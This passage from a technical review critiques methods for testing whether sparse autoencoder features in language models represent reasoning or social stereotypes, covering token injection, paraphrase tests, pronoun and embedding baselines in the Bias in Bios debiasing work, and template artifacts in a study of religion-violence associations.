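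Taking the best of eight methods also raises the score by chance, but this is a minor problem here. With 500 texts per condition, the d of an insertion with no effect would typically vary by about 0.06, so the best of eight would seldom reach 0.2. Adding more texts would reduce this chance variation, but it wouldn't remove a real response to disruption and would make that response look more certain.

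The protocol also lacks a positive control, which would be a feature with a well-established meaning that passes every step. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the score of zero out of 248 is due to the features or to a test that no feature could pass. A feature for French text, for instance, might become very active when someone inserts three French words into an English recipe. The protocol would classify it as token-driven, even though "French" would be a good label. Failing the injection test counts against a label only if the inserted words don't already carry the meaning the label describes.

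The search for counterexamples is also hard for a feature to pass. Gemini could write 50 texts of each kind over ten rounds, and three successes were enough, so a feature that stayed active on 94% of the paraphrases could still fail. Of the 153 features with listed search lengths, 75% needed no more than two rounds, which suggests that counterexamples were usually easy to find. Three searches ran for all ten rounds, and those features were not judged genuine either.

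Some of the printed counterexamples are also doubtful. One original text is a plan for examining the ethical problems of AI development, but its paraphrase simply asserts that the risks are greatest when developers collect data. The paraphrase contains hardly any reasoning, so a true reasoning feature might well be inactive on it. One supposed false positive does contain reasoning, since it describes someone working out whether their car tyres need air. Ma and colleagues report no human ratings of these texts.

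Their small steering test is inconclusive. Amplifying one of the top three features cut the model's accuracy on a science benchmark from 37.9% to 13.6%, a larger change than the "minimal changes" they describe in their abstract. They don't treat steering as a reliable sign of what a feature represents, because adding a few words to a model's output can also change its scores.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast and interpreted as having one meaning. A feature might respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning. Reasoning might also involve many features at once, or take a form that no single direction captures. They recommend treating a contrastive result as a hypothesis to test. That advice holds even if their test is too strict, because the features it rejected had high ranks and could easily have been given convincing labels.

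### Token concentration

Ma and colleagues also used a cheaper measure, which needs no new text. The token concentration ratio is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens:

$$C_i = \frac{\text{activation of feature } i \text{ on its top 30 tokens}}{\text{activation of feature } i \text{ on all tokens}}$$

The ratio would be near 1 for a feature that responds to one pronoun and low for a feature that is active on all kinds of words. Ma and colleagues treat a ratio above 0.5 as high dependency on particular tokens, and 30–78% of the candidates in each main combination exceeded that threshold.

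The ratio doesn't predict the injection results very well. At layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, the mathematics candidates had the lowest average ratio, 0.402, yet 90% of them responded to injected tokens. Candidates from the general dataset at layer 27 of Gemma 3 12B had the highest average, 0.714, but only 64% of them responded. One possible reason is that a cue can activate a feature on the words that follow it, which spreads the activation over many different tokens even though a single word triggered it.

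The opposite error is also possible, and it matters more for bias. A feature could be active on "caring" in sentences about women but not in sentences about men. All of its activation would fall on one token, giving a ratio of 1, even though it depends on the group as well as the word. A researcher can catch this by also checking the occurrences of "caring" where the feature is inactive, which the ratio ignores.

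Template datasets can inflate the ratio. If a study uses 400 sentences with the same structure, 30 different tokens may make up most of the text, and nearly every feature will have a high ratio. It is better to compute the ratio on varied text, or to compare it with those tokens' share of the dataset.

### Feature sensitivity

Injection tests whether a feature activates when it shouldn't, but not whether it activates when it should, which is called its sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure sensitivity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by checking how often a feature activates on new text similar to the examples that already activated it.

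To measure a feature's sensitivity, researchers collect 15 short passages that activate it, ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and count how many of those activate the feature. If seven do, the sensitivity is 0.7. They don't show GPT-4.1-mini a label for the feature, because labels are often too broad, and a feature would then seem unreliable when only its label was at fault.

Tian and colleagues tested 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the features tested, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning their labels predicted their activations well. But 82 of those (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) on no more than a fifth. Most features with good labels were therefore reliable, but not all.

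To check that the new texts were fair tests, the researchers had human annotators compare them with a feature's real examples, without telling them which texts were which. The annotators rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from those examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Ma and colleagues' counterexamples would benefit from the same kind of check.

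Low sensitivity shows that a label covers more than the feature does, but high sensitivity doesn't rule out a lexical artifact. If all 15 passages contain "she", the ten new ones probably will too, and a feature that responds only to the pronoun will get a perfect score.

Bias features may also be hard to test in this way. Tian and colleagues left out features for which they couldn't find 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and features that often became inactive when they shortened the passages to about 20 tokens. A feature for a particular stereotype could activate rarely, and it could depend on a group term several sentences back. Larger SAEs, which are more likely to contain such narrow features, also had lower sensitivity on average. It was 0.85–0.87 with about a million features and 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000.

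### When a paraphrase fails for another reason

A feature that responds to meaning can still become inactive on a paraphrase. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) shows how this happens in TopK SAEs, which score every feature at each token and keep only the k highest. If a paraphrase slightly lowers a feature's score, or slightly raises a competitor's, the feature can fall out of the top k even though the model's representation has barely changed.

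In SAEs trained on GPT-2, this mostly affected features that were active on 0.5–5% of the activation vectors. On average, these features stayed active on 64.5% of paraphrases with k at 32 and 49.7% with k at 128. A higher k moves the cut-off down to where many scores are close together, so small changes reorder them more easily. Features closest to the cut-off disappeared from 94.1% of paraphrases, and those furthest from it disappeared from 0.6%.

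Tian and colleagues found the reverse in a different kind of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, where average sensitivity was higher when more features could be active. The two studies used different models, types of SAE and ways of producing new text, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results. Huang and colleagues also left features below 0.5% out of their averages, and many stereotype features could fall in that range.

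Paraphrase tests are more informative if researchers record the feature's score before the SAE applies its cut-off. A fall from just above the cut-off to just below it is weak evidence of a lexical artifact, while a fall from far above it is much stronger evidence.

### Injecting words into text without a stereotype

Ma and colleagues' criteria also apply to bias, but the inserted words need to be tested separately. "Wait" is incidental to reasoning, whereas "she" and "nurse" are the group term and the attribute term of the stereotype itself. Inserting both at once would reintroduce part of the stereotype that the researcher wants to exclude.

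Suppose the candidate is the invented feature labelled "women in caring roles". The researcher inserts words into a few hundred recipes and compares the results with the unaltered recipes. The table shows what four kinds of feature should do.

| Inserted words | Feature for "she" | Feature for nursing | Feature for the two words together | Feature for the association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
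| "nurse" | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| "she" and "nurse" | Active | Active | Active | Uncertain |
| "window" and "slowly" | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

The last row is the random-word control. If "window" and "slowly" raise the activation as much as "she" does, the feature responds to the disruption. Ideally, the control words are about as common as the test words and appear in the same positions.

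The entry in the third row is uncertain because two loose words don't describe anyone as a nurse. A researcher can therefore use injection to identify a pronoun feature or a topic feature, but needs full sentences and the broken-link check to confirm an association.

Recipes aren't entirely neutral, since many people associate cooking with women. Repeating the test on weather reports would show whether the background text affects the result. Slurs are an exception, because a feature that activates on a slur in a recipe may be correctly labeled.

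### Rewording the stereotype and replacing the group term

In a paraphrase test, the researcher has to express the stereotype without its usual words. "She is a nurse, so she must be gentle" could become "My sister looks after patients on a ward, so naturally her touch is soft". If the feature is inactive on the new sentence, rewording the job, the trait and the group term one at a time would show which change was responsible.

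The paraphrase also has to keep the stereotype. "My sister works on a ward and has a soft touch" describes one person and no longer gives her job as the reason to think she is gentle. A feature for the stereotype could reasonably be less active on this sentence, just as a reasoning feature could be inactive on Ma and colleagues' bare assertion about ethical risks. People who know the stereotype should therefore confirm, without seeing the feature's activations, that each paraphrase still expresses it.

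Replacing a group term with a name can either preserve the reference to the group or remove it. "Emily" still signals a woman to most English speakers, so a feature for an association about women should remain active when "Emily" replaces "the woman". But "Emily" indicates little about age, so using it to replace "the 78-year-old" removes the stereotype about old people, and a feature for that stereotype should become inactive. The control set of MBBQ, the multilingual question-answering test, uses names to remove stereotypes in this way. Before using names to preserve the reference to a group, researchers should check that the model links each name with that group, for instance by asking it to choose a pronoun.

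### What bias studies have tried so far

None of the bias studies described so far uses token injection to test a bias feature. The most similar tests, MBBQ's name substitutions and the removal of names and pronouns in Bias in Bios, examine the outputs of models and classifiers rather than features.

Some of the features selected in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* may respond only to an answer word such as "grandfather". An easy way to find them would be to insert that word into a few hundred recipes and see which features activate. The study compared its features with the words in the model's output vocabulary, but this shows what a feature promotes, not what activates it.

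The same study's use of several languages comes closer to a paraphrase test. Translation replaces nearly every word while keeping most of the meaning, so a feature that responds to one English word should not activate on the translation. The researchers removed individual features and compared the effects on stereotyped output in English, Spanish and Dutch. Depending on the SAE, only 6–18% of the features they evaluated had effects that met their criterion for being independent of language. This doesn't prove that the others respond to particular words, because a feature could activate on the same stereotype in all three languages and still affect the output differently in each. Recording each feature's activation on the existing MBBQ translations would test directly whether it depends on wording.

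## The Bias in Bios test and the pronoun baseline

Deleting words from a text, the opposite control to token injection, has changed how researchers interpret one well-known bias result. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, then removed most of its reliance on gender by ablating 55 SAE features. Other researchers reproduced the result but also found that ablating features for words such as "she" could produce most of it.

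### A classifier that learns the wrong signal

Marks and colleagues drew two sets of biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, which labels each biography with a profession and a gender. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The researchers ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a small language model, and averaged its layer 4 activation vectors over all the tokens. They trained a linear classifier on these averages, using only the ambiguous set, in which every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. The labels therefore don't indicate whether the classifier should learn profession or gender.

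On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. (An earlier version of the paper gives 63% for profession.) Gender and profession point to the same answer in half of the balanced biographies and to opposite answers in the other half, so an ideal profession classifier would score 100% on profession and 50% on gender. This classifier had mostly learned gender, and in the group where it did worst, it got only 24.4% of professions right.

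This bias comes from the researchers' choice of training texts. Pythia-70M may also associate women with nursing, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

### How SHIFT works

The method is called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps.

1. Estimate how much each feature matters to the classifier. For a biography x with the correct label y, the classifier's loss is m(x) = −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability it gives to that label. A feature's effect is the change in loss when its activation becomes zero:

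$$\text{effect}_i = m(x \text{ with } f_i = 0) - m(x)$$

2. Have a person read the top passages and promoted words of each important feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same ambiguous set, with those features still ablated.

Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated each feature's effect from gradients. They found 67 important features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. One of the 55 is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that is active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

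| Pythia-70M classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT predicted profession as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although no step used balanced labels. On a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, it raised profession accuracy from 67.7% to 95.0%, again matching a classifier trained on balanced data. The random ablations changed almost nothing, so the choice of features matters, but that control doesn't show what the chosen features respond to.

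### Why an embedding feature can only know the token

Marks and colleagues note in an appendix that many of the features simply detect gendered pronouns or names. Some of these come from an SAE trained on the model's embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer runs.

An embedding works like an entry in a dictionary. If the token at position p is t_p, the vector there is E(t_p), and a feature's activation is

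$$f_i(E(t_p))$$

This expression doesn't depend on the other tokens, so the activation on "she" is the same in a nurse's biography, a novel and a shipping report. An embedding feature may cover several related words, such as "she", "her" and "Ms", because training tends to give such words similar vectors. But it can't represent whom the biography is about, or connect that person's gender with a job, because information from other tokens only arrives in later layers.

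Ablating an embedding feature can still have large effects, because every later layer computes its activations from the altered embeddings. If the ablation removes the part of the "she" embedding that signals a woman, later layers don't receive it.

### Ablating only the embedding features

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) repeated the Pythia-70M experiment with features from different parts of the model. Their biased classifier predicted profession with 59% accuracy. Ablating gender features in the embeddings and layers 0–4 raised accuracy to 88%, while ablating only those in the embeddings raised it to 86%.

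A later re-analysis found the same pattern with the original 55 features and also reported the worst group.

| Features ablated | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None (original paper) | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| 45 features from later layers | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76% |

The ten embedding features alone raise overall accuracy by 23.7 points, about 89% of the gain from all 55 features, and account for 93% of the gain for the worst group. The 45 later features alone raise overall accuracy by 22.1 points. All 55 together raise it by only 26.6 points, which suggests that the two sets carry much of the same information. A later feature might respond to "she" indirectly, for instance by being active on the words that follow it.

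The later features could also contain a contextual representation of gender. Ablating them along with the embedding features adds about three points of accuracy, but that small gain could instead come from words that the ten features miss.

### Deleting the words

In the same re-analysis, the researchers then tested a method without SAEs. They deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the ambiguous biographies and trained an ordinary linear classifier at layer 1. Its accuracy was 93.7% on profession and 89.2% for the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining on both measures.

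The comparison isn't quite equal, because SHIFT used layer 4 rather than layer 1. At layer 4, the word-deletion classifier reached only 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. If the experimenters chose layer 1 by looking at results on balanced data, they also used information that SHIFT doesn't use. Word deletion is clearly a strong baseline, but the evidence that it beats SHIFT depends on the choice of layer.

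The task may not need a language model's layers at all. Using the embeddings of a different model, the re-analysis trained a classifier on the biased data with gendered words removed, and it reached 92.7% on balanced data. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 89%. The surprising order comes from a single random seed, so it may be chance, but both figures are high for a classifier that ignores word order completely. If a biography has T tokens and token v occurs n_v times, then the classifier's score, apart from a constant, is

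$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_v n_v\,\big(w \cdot E(v)\big)$$

where w is the classifier's list of weights. Each token has one fixed weight, w · E(v), so the score is just a weighted word count. "Hospital" and "research" are enough to separate most nurses from most professors, and "she" and "he" are enough to separate most women from most men.

### What the baselines change

If the SAEs' only gender features had been for the most common gendered words, SHIFT would probably have worked about as well. It would also have worked if the features represented a richer concept of gender, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures which of the two the ablated features represent.

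Most of these features are group detectors, in the terms used earlier. Ablating them can be valuable because it removes information about a person's gender from a classifier that shouldn't use it. But none of the results depends on a feature that links women with nursing, so the experiment isn't evidence of a bias feature in the strict sense.

According to the re-analysis, the dataset is too simple to test SHIFT, so the result doesn't show that the method fails. Deleting words works only when someone already knows that gender is the problem and can list the words that signal it. SHIFT requires neither, since a person can discover an unwanted signal by reading the features. That advantage would matter more for a trait like social class, which English speakers signal through schools, hobbies and turns of phrase that no one could list in full.

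A better test would use biographies in which word counts do not reliably indicate the subject's gender. In an invented example, a nurse named Mark trained under a surgeon named Ruth: "She taught him to suture, she got him his first post, and her ward is now his." Feminine pronouns come first and are about as frequent as masculine ones, but the subject is a man. Features that represent the subject's gender should indicate a man, while features for pronouns would give mixed results.

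### Automated versions of the test

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality, which they call spurious correlation removal (SCR). Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included it in a set of eight measures for comparing SAEs. Both versions compute the share of the lost accuracy that ablation restores:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

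Here A is accuracy on the intended label, measured before ablation, after ablation, or for a classifier trained directly on that label. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none, and that the biased classifier is not retrained. With the Pythia-70M figures above, ablating all 55 features would score 0.86, and ablating only the ten embedding features would score 0.76. An SAE whose features detected only individual words would therefore get a high score.

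SAEBench selects features without human inspection. The researchers train a second classifier to predict the unwanted label, such as gender, and ablate the features that contribute most to its predictions. In the 2024 paper, a language model could also classify each feature by whether it concerned gender or a profession. This can filter out irrelevant features, but it doesn't separate features for gendered words from features for the concept of gender, because the model would correctly classify a feature for "she" as concerning gender.

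The newer tests use more varied data. SAEBench has four pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, such as books and CDs. In the reviews, the unwanted signal is whether the customer liked the product. That might be harder to remove with a word list, since "not as good as I hoped" contains "good". But neither paper reports a word-deletion baseline for any of these pairs, and the only embedding result is the one for nurses and professors, so it isn't clear whether the new data have the same problem.

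SAEBench includes a related control, a Pythia-1B model with random weights. Linear classifiers on its activations averaged 84% on a separate set of text classification tasks, compared with 94% for the trained model. The random model has learned nothing about meaning, so much of that 84% probably comes from the words in the texts. SAEs trained on the random model did much worse on SCR, which suggests that SCR depends on something the trained model learned. What it learned could still be a fact about words, such as the similarity between "she" and "her".

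Some of the scores don't measure gender bias. The biased classifiers that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, so the researchers ablated profession features and measured how well the classifiers then identified gender. For nurses and professors, gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% and profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. Ablating profession features may be a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates two concepts, but it makes the classifier rely more on gender. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) therefore overstates what higher SCR scores show when it interprets them as "stronger disentanglement and debiasing".

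SCR also has problems as a measure of SAE quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested it on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could calculate how well each SAE had recovered them. With ten features ablated, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect one. Better SAEs still tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.65), so the score isn't meaningless, but it varied widely when he changed the artificial data. With 500 features ablated, better SAEs tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.64). Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, advises against using SCR. His objection is separate from the pronoun problem.

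### Two baselines for other bias studies

Any study that credits SAE features with representing a social group or a stereotype can run the same two comparisons.

For the word-deletion baseline, the researcher lists the obvious group terms before looking at any features, removes them from the texts and repeats the analysis. Deletion can leave broken sentences, so it helps to try neutral replacements as well, such as "they" for "she". Deleting random words as a control would show how much of any change comes from damage to the text. If the claim is about one feature, the researcher can also record its activation on the edited texts. If a feature for women stays active on "a mother of two" after every pronoun is removed, it responds to more than pronouns, though "mother" is itself a gendered word.

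The embedding baseline repeats the selection and ablation with features from an embedding SAE. It needs no word list, so it also covers words the researcher didn't think of. Not every model has a suitable embedding SAE. For Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues left out the available ones, which were experimental and had only 4,000 features. If the study involves classification, a linear classifier trained on averaged embeddings is a substitute that takes little compute.

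Each comparison should use the same layer, training data and number of seeds where possible, and should report results for the worst group as well as the average. If the baselines match the SAE result, the study has no evidence that its features capture more than particular words. If the SAE result is clearly better, the difference needs explaining. With only the deletion baseline, it could still come from less obvious words, such as first names.

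The embedding layer is also useful for checking the two-by-two test for an association between a group and an attribute. An embedding feature has the same activation on "caring" after "Women are" as after "Men are", so its interaction at that word is exactly zero. But if the researcher takes the maximum over the sentence, a feature that merely responds to two words can seem to represent an association. Suppose an embedding feature has an activation of 4 on "men", 3 on "caring" and 0 on everything else. The maximums for "Women are caring", "Women are logical", "Men are caring" and "Men are logical" are 3, 0, 4 and 4, so the interaction is

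$$3 - 0 - 4 + 4 = 3$$

This feature can't represent a link between women and caring, so the whole score comes from the choice of summary. Running the test on embedding features first would reveal the mistake before it affected the results from later layers.

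## Features that respond to the prompt template

A structural artifact is a feature that seems to track stereotyped content but responds to the template, position, length or format of the text. In the invented nurse study, for example, the 200 stereotyped sentences all share the pattern "... is a ..., so ... must be ...", even after a researcher deletes every gendered word.

A shared template can distort results in two opposite ways. If only the stereotyped texts use it, contrastive selection will pick out features that respond to the template. If both sets use it, those features cancel out of the contrast but inflate any count of features the two sets share. The best-known SAE result on religion and violence relies on such a count.

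### Sources of structural features

Language models process the first token of a text differently from the others. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), activation vectors at the first position are generally more than ten times as long as those elsewhere. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes this to the token's position rather than its meaning. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention step applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. Full stops and newlines can behave similarly.

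SAEs inherit this quirk. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and found features that peak on the marker that opens every text. One feature, automatically labelled as being about the word "this", reached an activation of 245 on the marker, and another, labelled as weight loss, reached 100.5. The labels may still be accurate, since steering with the weight-loss feature changed the output in line with its label. But a ranking by maximum activation would put such features near the top for any text. They also found features active on more than 90% of tokens, including one with a label about climate change.

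Dropping the first token doesn't always solve the problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, but only 3% once they excluded the first token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction still accounted for 99.7% after that exclusion.

Other features respond to position throughout a text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked for them among Gemma 2 2B features active on more than 10% of tokens. They ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and measured the activation vector's component along each feature's direction at each token. They correlated this component with the token's distance from the start of the text, the last newline or the last full stop, and found a distinct group of features for each. The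 paragraph features did not respond to newlines that the researchers had added only as formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that is active on the first token of a text, whether the text begins with "Every", "Buy" or "Frederick". In a bias study, a position feature could separate two sets of sentences just because the trait comes ninth in one set and fourth in the other.

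Length matters partly because longer texts contain later positions. It can also affect results because software often pads short texts with empty tokens. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a write-up that LessWrong's automated moderation rejected, describes an informal experiment on 70 texts in which averaging over the padding hid most of the target features. After the correction, the best "mathematics" feature was active on symbols such as + and =. The experiment found only weak features for formal and conversational text, but it used just ten texts of each type, so this is little evidence against features for register. Shan and Mueller's features for formal and technical language suggest that register features exist.

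Each source of structural artifacts calls for its own control stimulus.

| Source | Control stimulus |
|---|---|
| Shared sentence frame | Neutral nouns in the same frame, such as "This is a bakery" |
| First token | Unrelated texts with the same opening marker, and the stereotype after a neutral first sentence |
| Position | The same sentence after neutral introductions of different lengths |
| Length | Neutral texts with the same number of tokens |
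| Punctuation | Neutral sentences with the same punctuation, and the stereotype without its full stop |
| List format | A list of tools in the same layout, and the stereotype as ordinary prose |
| Register | Neutral content in casual prose, and the stereotype in formal prose |

A structural feature stays active when the structure remains and the stereotype disappears. When the stereotype remains and the structure changes, its activation falls.

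### Religion and violence in five models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, Simbeck and Mahran (2025) investigated whether models associate particular religions with violence. They chose 13 terms each for Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism and 12 for Judaism, including "church", "mosque" and "rabbi". They also chose 12 terms for violence, such as "terrorist", "bomb" and "massacre". They put each term into a short sentence such as "This is the Quran" or "This is a church", because single words had given less stable results.

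They submitted the sentences to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs for several open models, and stored the 20 most active features for each one. They then pooled the features for each religion and counted how many also appeared in the violence pool. If F_R is the set of features for a religion and F_V the set for violence, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap}_R = \lvert F_R \cap F_V \rvert$$

To compare models, they divided each religion's overlap by the average for all five religions and called the result the Violence Association Index:

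$$\text{VAI}_R = \frac{\text{overlap}_R}{\text{mean overlap of the five religions}} \times 100$$

In Gemma-2-9B, Islam shares 22 features with violence and each of the other religions shares 17. The mean is 18, so the index is 22 / 18 × 100 = 122 for Islam and 94 for the others. The table gives the overlaps for all five models. Gemma-2-9B-IT is a version of Gemma-2-9B that Google trained to follow instructions.

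| Model | Christianity | Judaism | Buddhism | Hinduism | Islam | Islam's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 37 | 37 | 37 | 36 | 45 | 117 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 22 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 24 | 27 | 24 | 24 | 28 | 110 |
| GPT-2 Small | 35 | 35 | 36 | 38 | 42 | 113 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 109 |

Islam ranks highest in all five models. If the models were independent and every religion had an equal chance of coming first, the same religion would lead in all five only once in 625 times. But three of the models belong to the Gemma 2 family and all five received the same words, so chance agreement is more likely than that. A shuffled-label test would give a better estimate. Still, the result fits earlier research, cited by Simbeck and Mahran, in which models linked "Muslim" with "terrorist".

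The size of the lead is much less consistent. Islam is eight features ahead of the next religion in Gemma-2-2B, but only one ahead in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B. A lead of one feature might disappear if the SAE were retrained. When Delisle and Tan repeatedly trained SAEs on the same model from different random seeds, only 44–68% of the features had a close match in another run, depending on the model. Their SAEs were not the ones on Neuronpedia, so the exact percentages may not apply here.

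### What the common floor consists of

In Gemma-2-9B, Christianity, Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism each share exactly 17 features with terrorism. Most of the 17 probably come from the prompt template, since what the model has learned about each religion would be unlikely to produce the same count four times.

"This is a mosque" and "This is a bomb" are identical until the noun, so the SAE features on "This is a" are the same in both sentences. Any feature active enough on those three words, or on the opening marker, to enter both top-20 lists will count as shared.

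The number of template features a search returns depends on how it ranks them. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, the default ranking uses every token of the text, but users can rank by selected tokens only. In its example, selecting the title in a sentence about *Great Expectations* changed the results and put a feature for "Great" first. Simbeck and Mahran don't report selecting the religious term or hiding the opening marker. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, warns that activations on the marker can "drown out other results" and describes a filter for it in a newer search tool.

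The frame's words probably also activate their own features. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) examined layer 8 of one of the GPT-2 Small SAEs that Simbeck and Mahran used and found that a single token could activate 76% of the features. In the Gemma models, "This is a" may contribute more than the opening marker, because Delisle and Tan found Gemma 2 less affected by extreme activations than the Llama models.

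Simbeck and Mahran write in their appendix that an identical sentence structure should spread any background noise equally over the categories, so that it averages out. The noise does cancel in a subtraction, since 22 − 17 leaves five extra features for Islam whatever the other 17 are, but it doesn't cancel in the index, which is a ratio. If all 17 came from the shared sentence frame, removing them would leave overlaps of 5 for Islam and 0 for the rest. The mean would then be 1, and Islam's index would be 500. The frame would make every religion look associated with violence while making the difference between religions look small.

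### The bakery control

Putting neutral nouns in the same template would show how much of the overlap comes from the template. A researcher could write 13 sentences such as "This is a bakery" and "This is an atlas", pool their top-20 features, and count how many also appear in the violence pool. Simbeck and Mahran's appendix lists no such control.

In Gemma-2-9B, the overlap with violence is 22 features for Islam and 17 for the four other religions. If neutral nouns such as "bakeries" also had an overlap of 17, the four other religions would be no closer to violence than the neutral nouns are, and Islam would have five features above that baseline. If the neutral nouns had an overlap of 5, most of the 17 would reflect something that religions and violence have in common, perhaps that both appear often in the news. If the neutral nouns reached 22, Islam's overlap would not be unusual.

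The neutral nouns have to resemble the religious ones in other ways. The violence list includes kinds of people, such as "militant" and "extremist", and the religious lists include "imam", "priest" and "monk". "This is a plumber" would therefore be a better control for "This is an imam" than "This is a bakery". The nouns should also be similarly rare, because the model may split rare words such as "Quran" or "menorah" into several tokens, giving a feature more positions where it can be active.

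Overlap also tends to grow with the number of features in each pool. In a hypothetical example, Islam's prompts activate 60 features and share 22 with violence, while Christianity's activate 40 and share 17. Islam has the larger overlap, but only 37% of its features are shared, compared with 43% for Christianity. Reporting the size of each pool alongside the overlap would let readers account for this difference.

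The paper's one figure of this kind also conflicts with another of its results. Simbeck and Mahran report that all the religious prompts together activated 18 distinct features in Gemma-2-9B. Yet Islam alone shares 22 features with violence, and its prompts must have activated all 22. Even a single prompt could supply 20. The 18 may instead count features that recur across prompts, since it appears in the part of the table headed "intra-group overlap". Simbeck and Mahran don't list the features, so it isn't clear whether the description or one of the numbers is wrong. The corresponding totals for the other four models are all larger than their overlaps.

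The five extra features for Islam are the most interesting part of the result, but the count doesn't show what they represent. They can hardly be association features in the strict sense, because no prompt in the study contains both a group and an attribute. Still, a terrorism feature that activated on "This is a mosque" would be a serious finding, because mentioning the group alone would be enough to activate the attribute. A feature for news from the Middle East could produce the same count without representing violence. Testing the five features on other sentences would distinguish these cases, and leaving out one Islamic term at a time would show whether a single word, such as "burka", accounts for the lead.

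### Crime words in the top passages

For their second measure, Simbeck and Mahran collected the top passages of the 20 features per prompt for each religion. They searched these passages for 12 words such as "terrorism", "attack" and "shooting", and reported the matches as a percentage of the passages.

| Model | Christianity | Judaism | Buddhism | Hinduism | Islam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.87% | 1.82% | 1.73% | 1.87% | 2.02% |
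| Gemma-2-9B | 2.77% | 2.75% | 2.73% | 2.68% | 2.98% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2.44% | 2.20% | 2.12% | 2.65% | 3.46% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6.43% | 6.74% | 6.72% | 7.13% | 6.88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.52% | 2.54% | 3.26% | 4.44% | 3.23% |

Islam has the highest percentage in the three Gemma models and Hinduism in the other two. Most of the gaps are small. In Gemma-2-2B, Islam has 2.02% of 23,180 passages and Christianity 1.87% of 23,695. If every passage were an independent observation with at most one match, the standard error of the difference would be

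$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{23{,}180} + \frac{1}{23{,}695}\right)} \approx 0.13 \text{ percentage points}$$

where p is the combined rate of 1.94%. The observed gap of 0.15 points is barely larger, so it could easily be chance.

The passages aren't independent, which further weakens the evidence. If a feature for "This is a" enters the top 20 for every prompt, its passages are counted for all five religions, which makes their percentages more similar. The totals also suggest that the same passages are counted many times within one religion. In Gemma-2-9B, Christianity has 9,675 passages for 13 prompts and Judaism has 8,880 for 12, or about 740 per prompt for each. We would expect this if a feature's passages were added again for each prompt that activated it.

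With 20 features per prompt, 740 passages is about 37 per feature. The gap between Islam and Christianity in that model is 0.21 points, or roughly 20 matches. A single feature with passages about terrorism could produce the whole gap by reaching the top 20 for one of Islam's prompts. The larger gap in Gemma-2-9B-IT is about 210 matches, which a few features could still produce if they recurred across several prompts. Counting each feature once and comparing the average rate per feature would remove the repeats.

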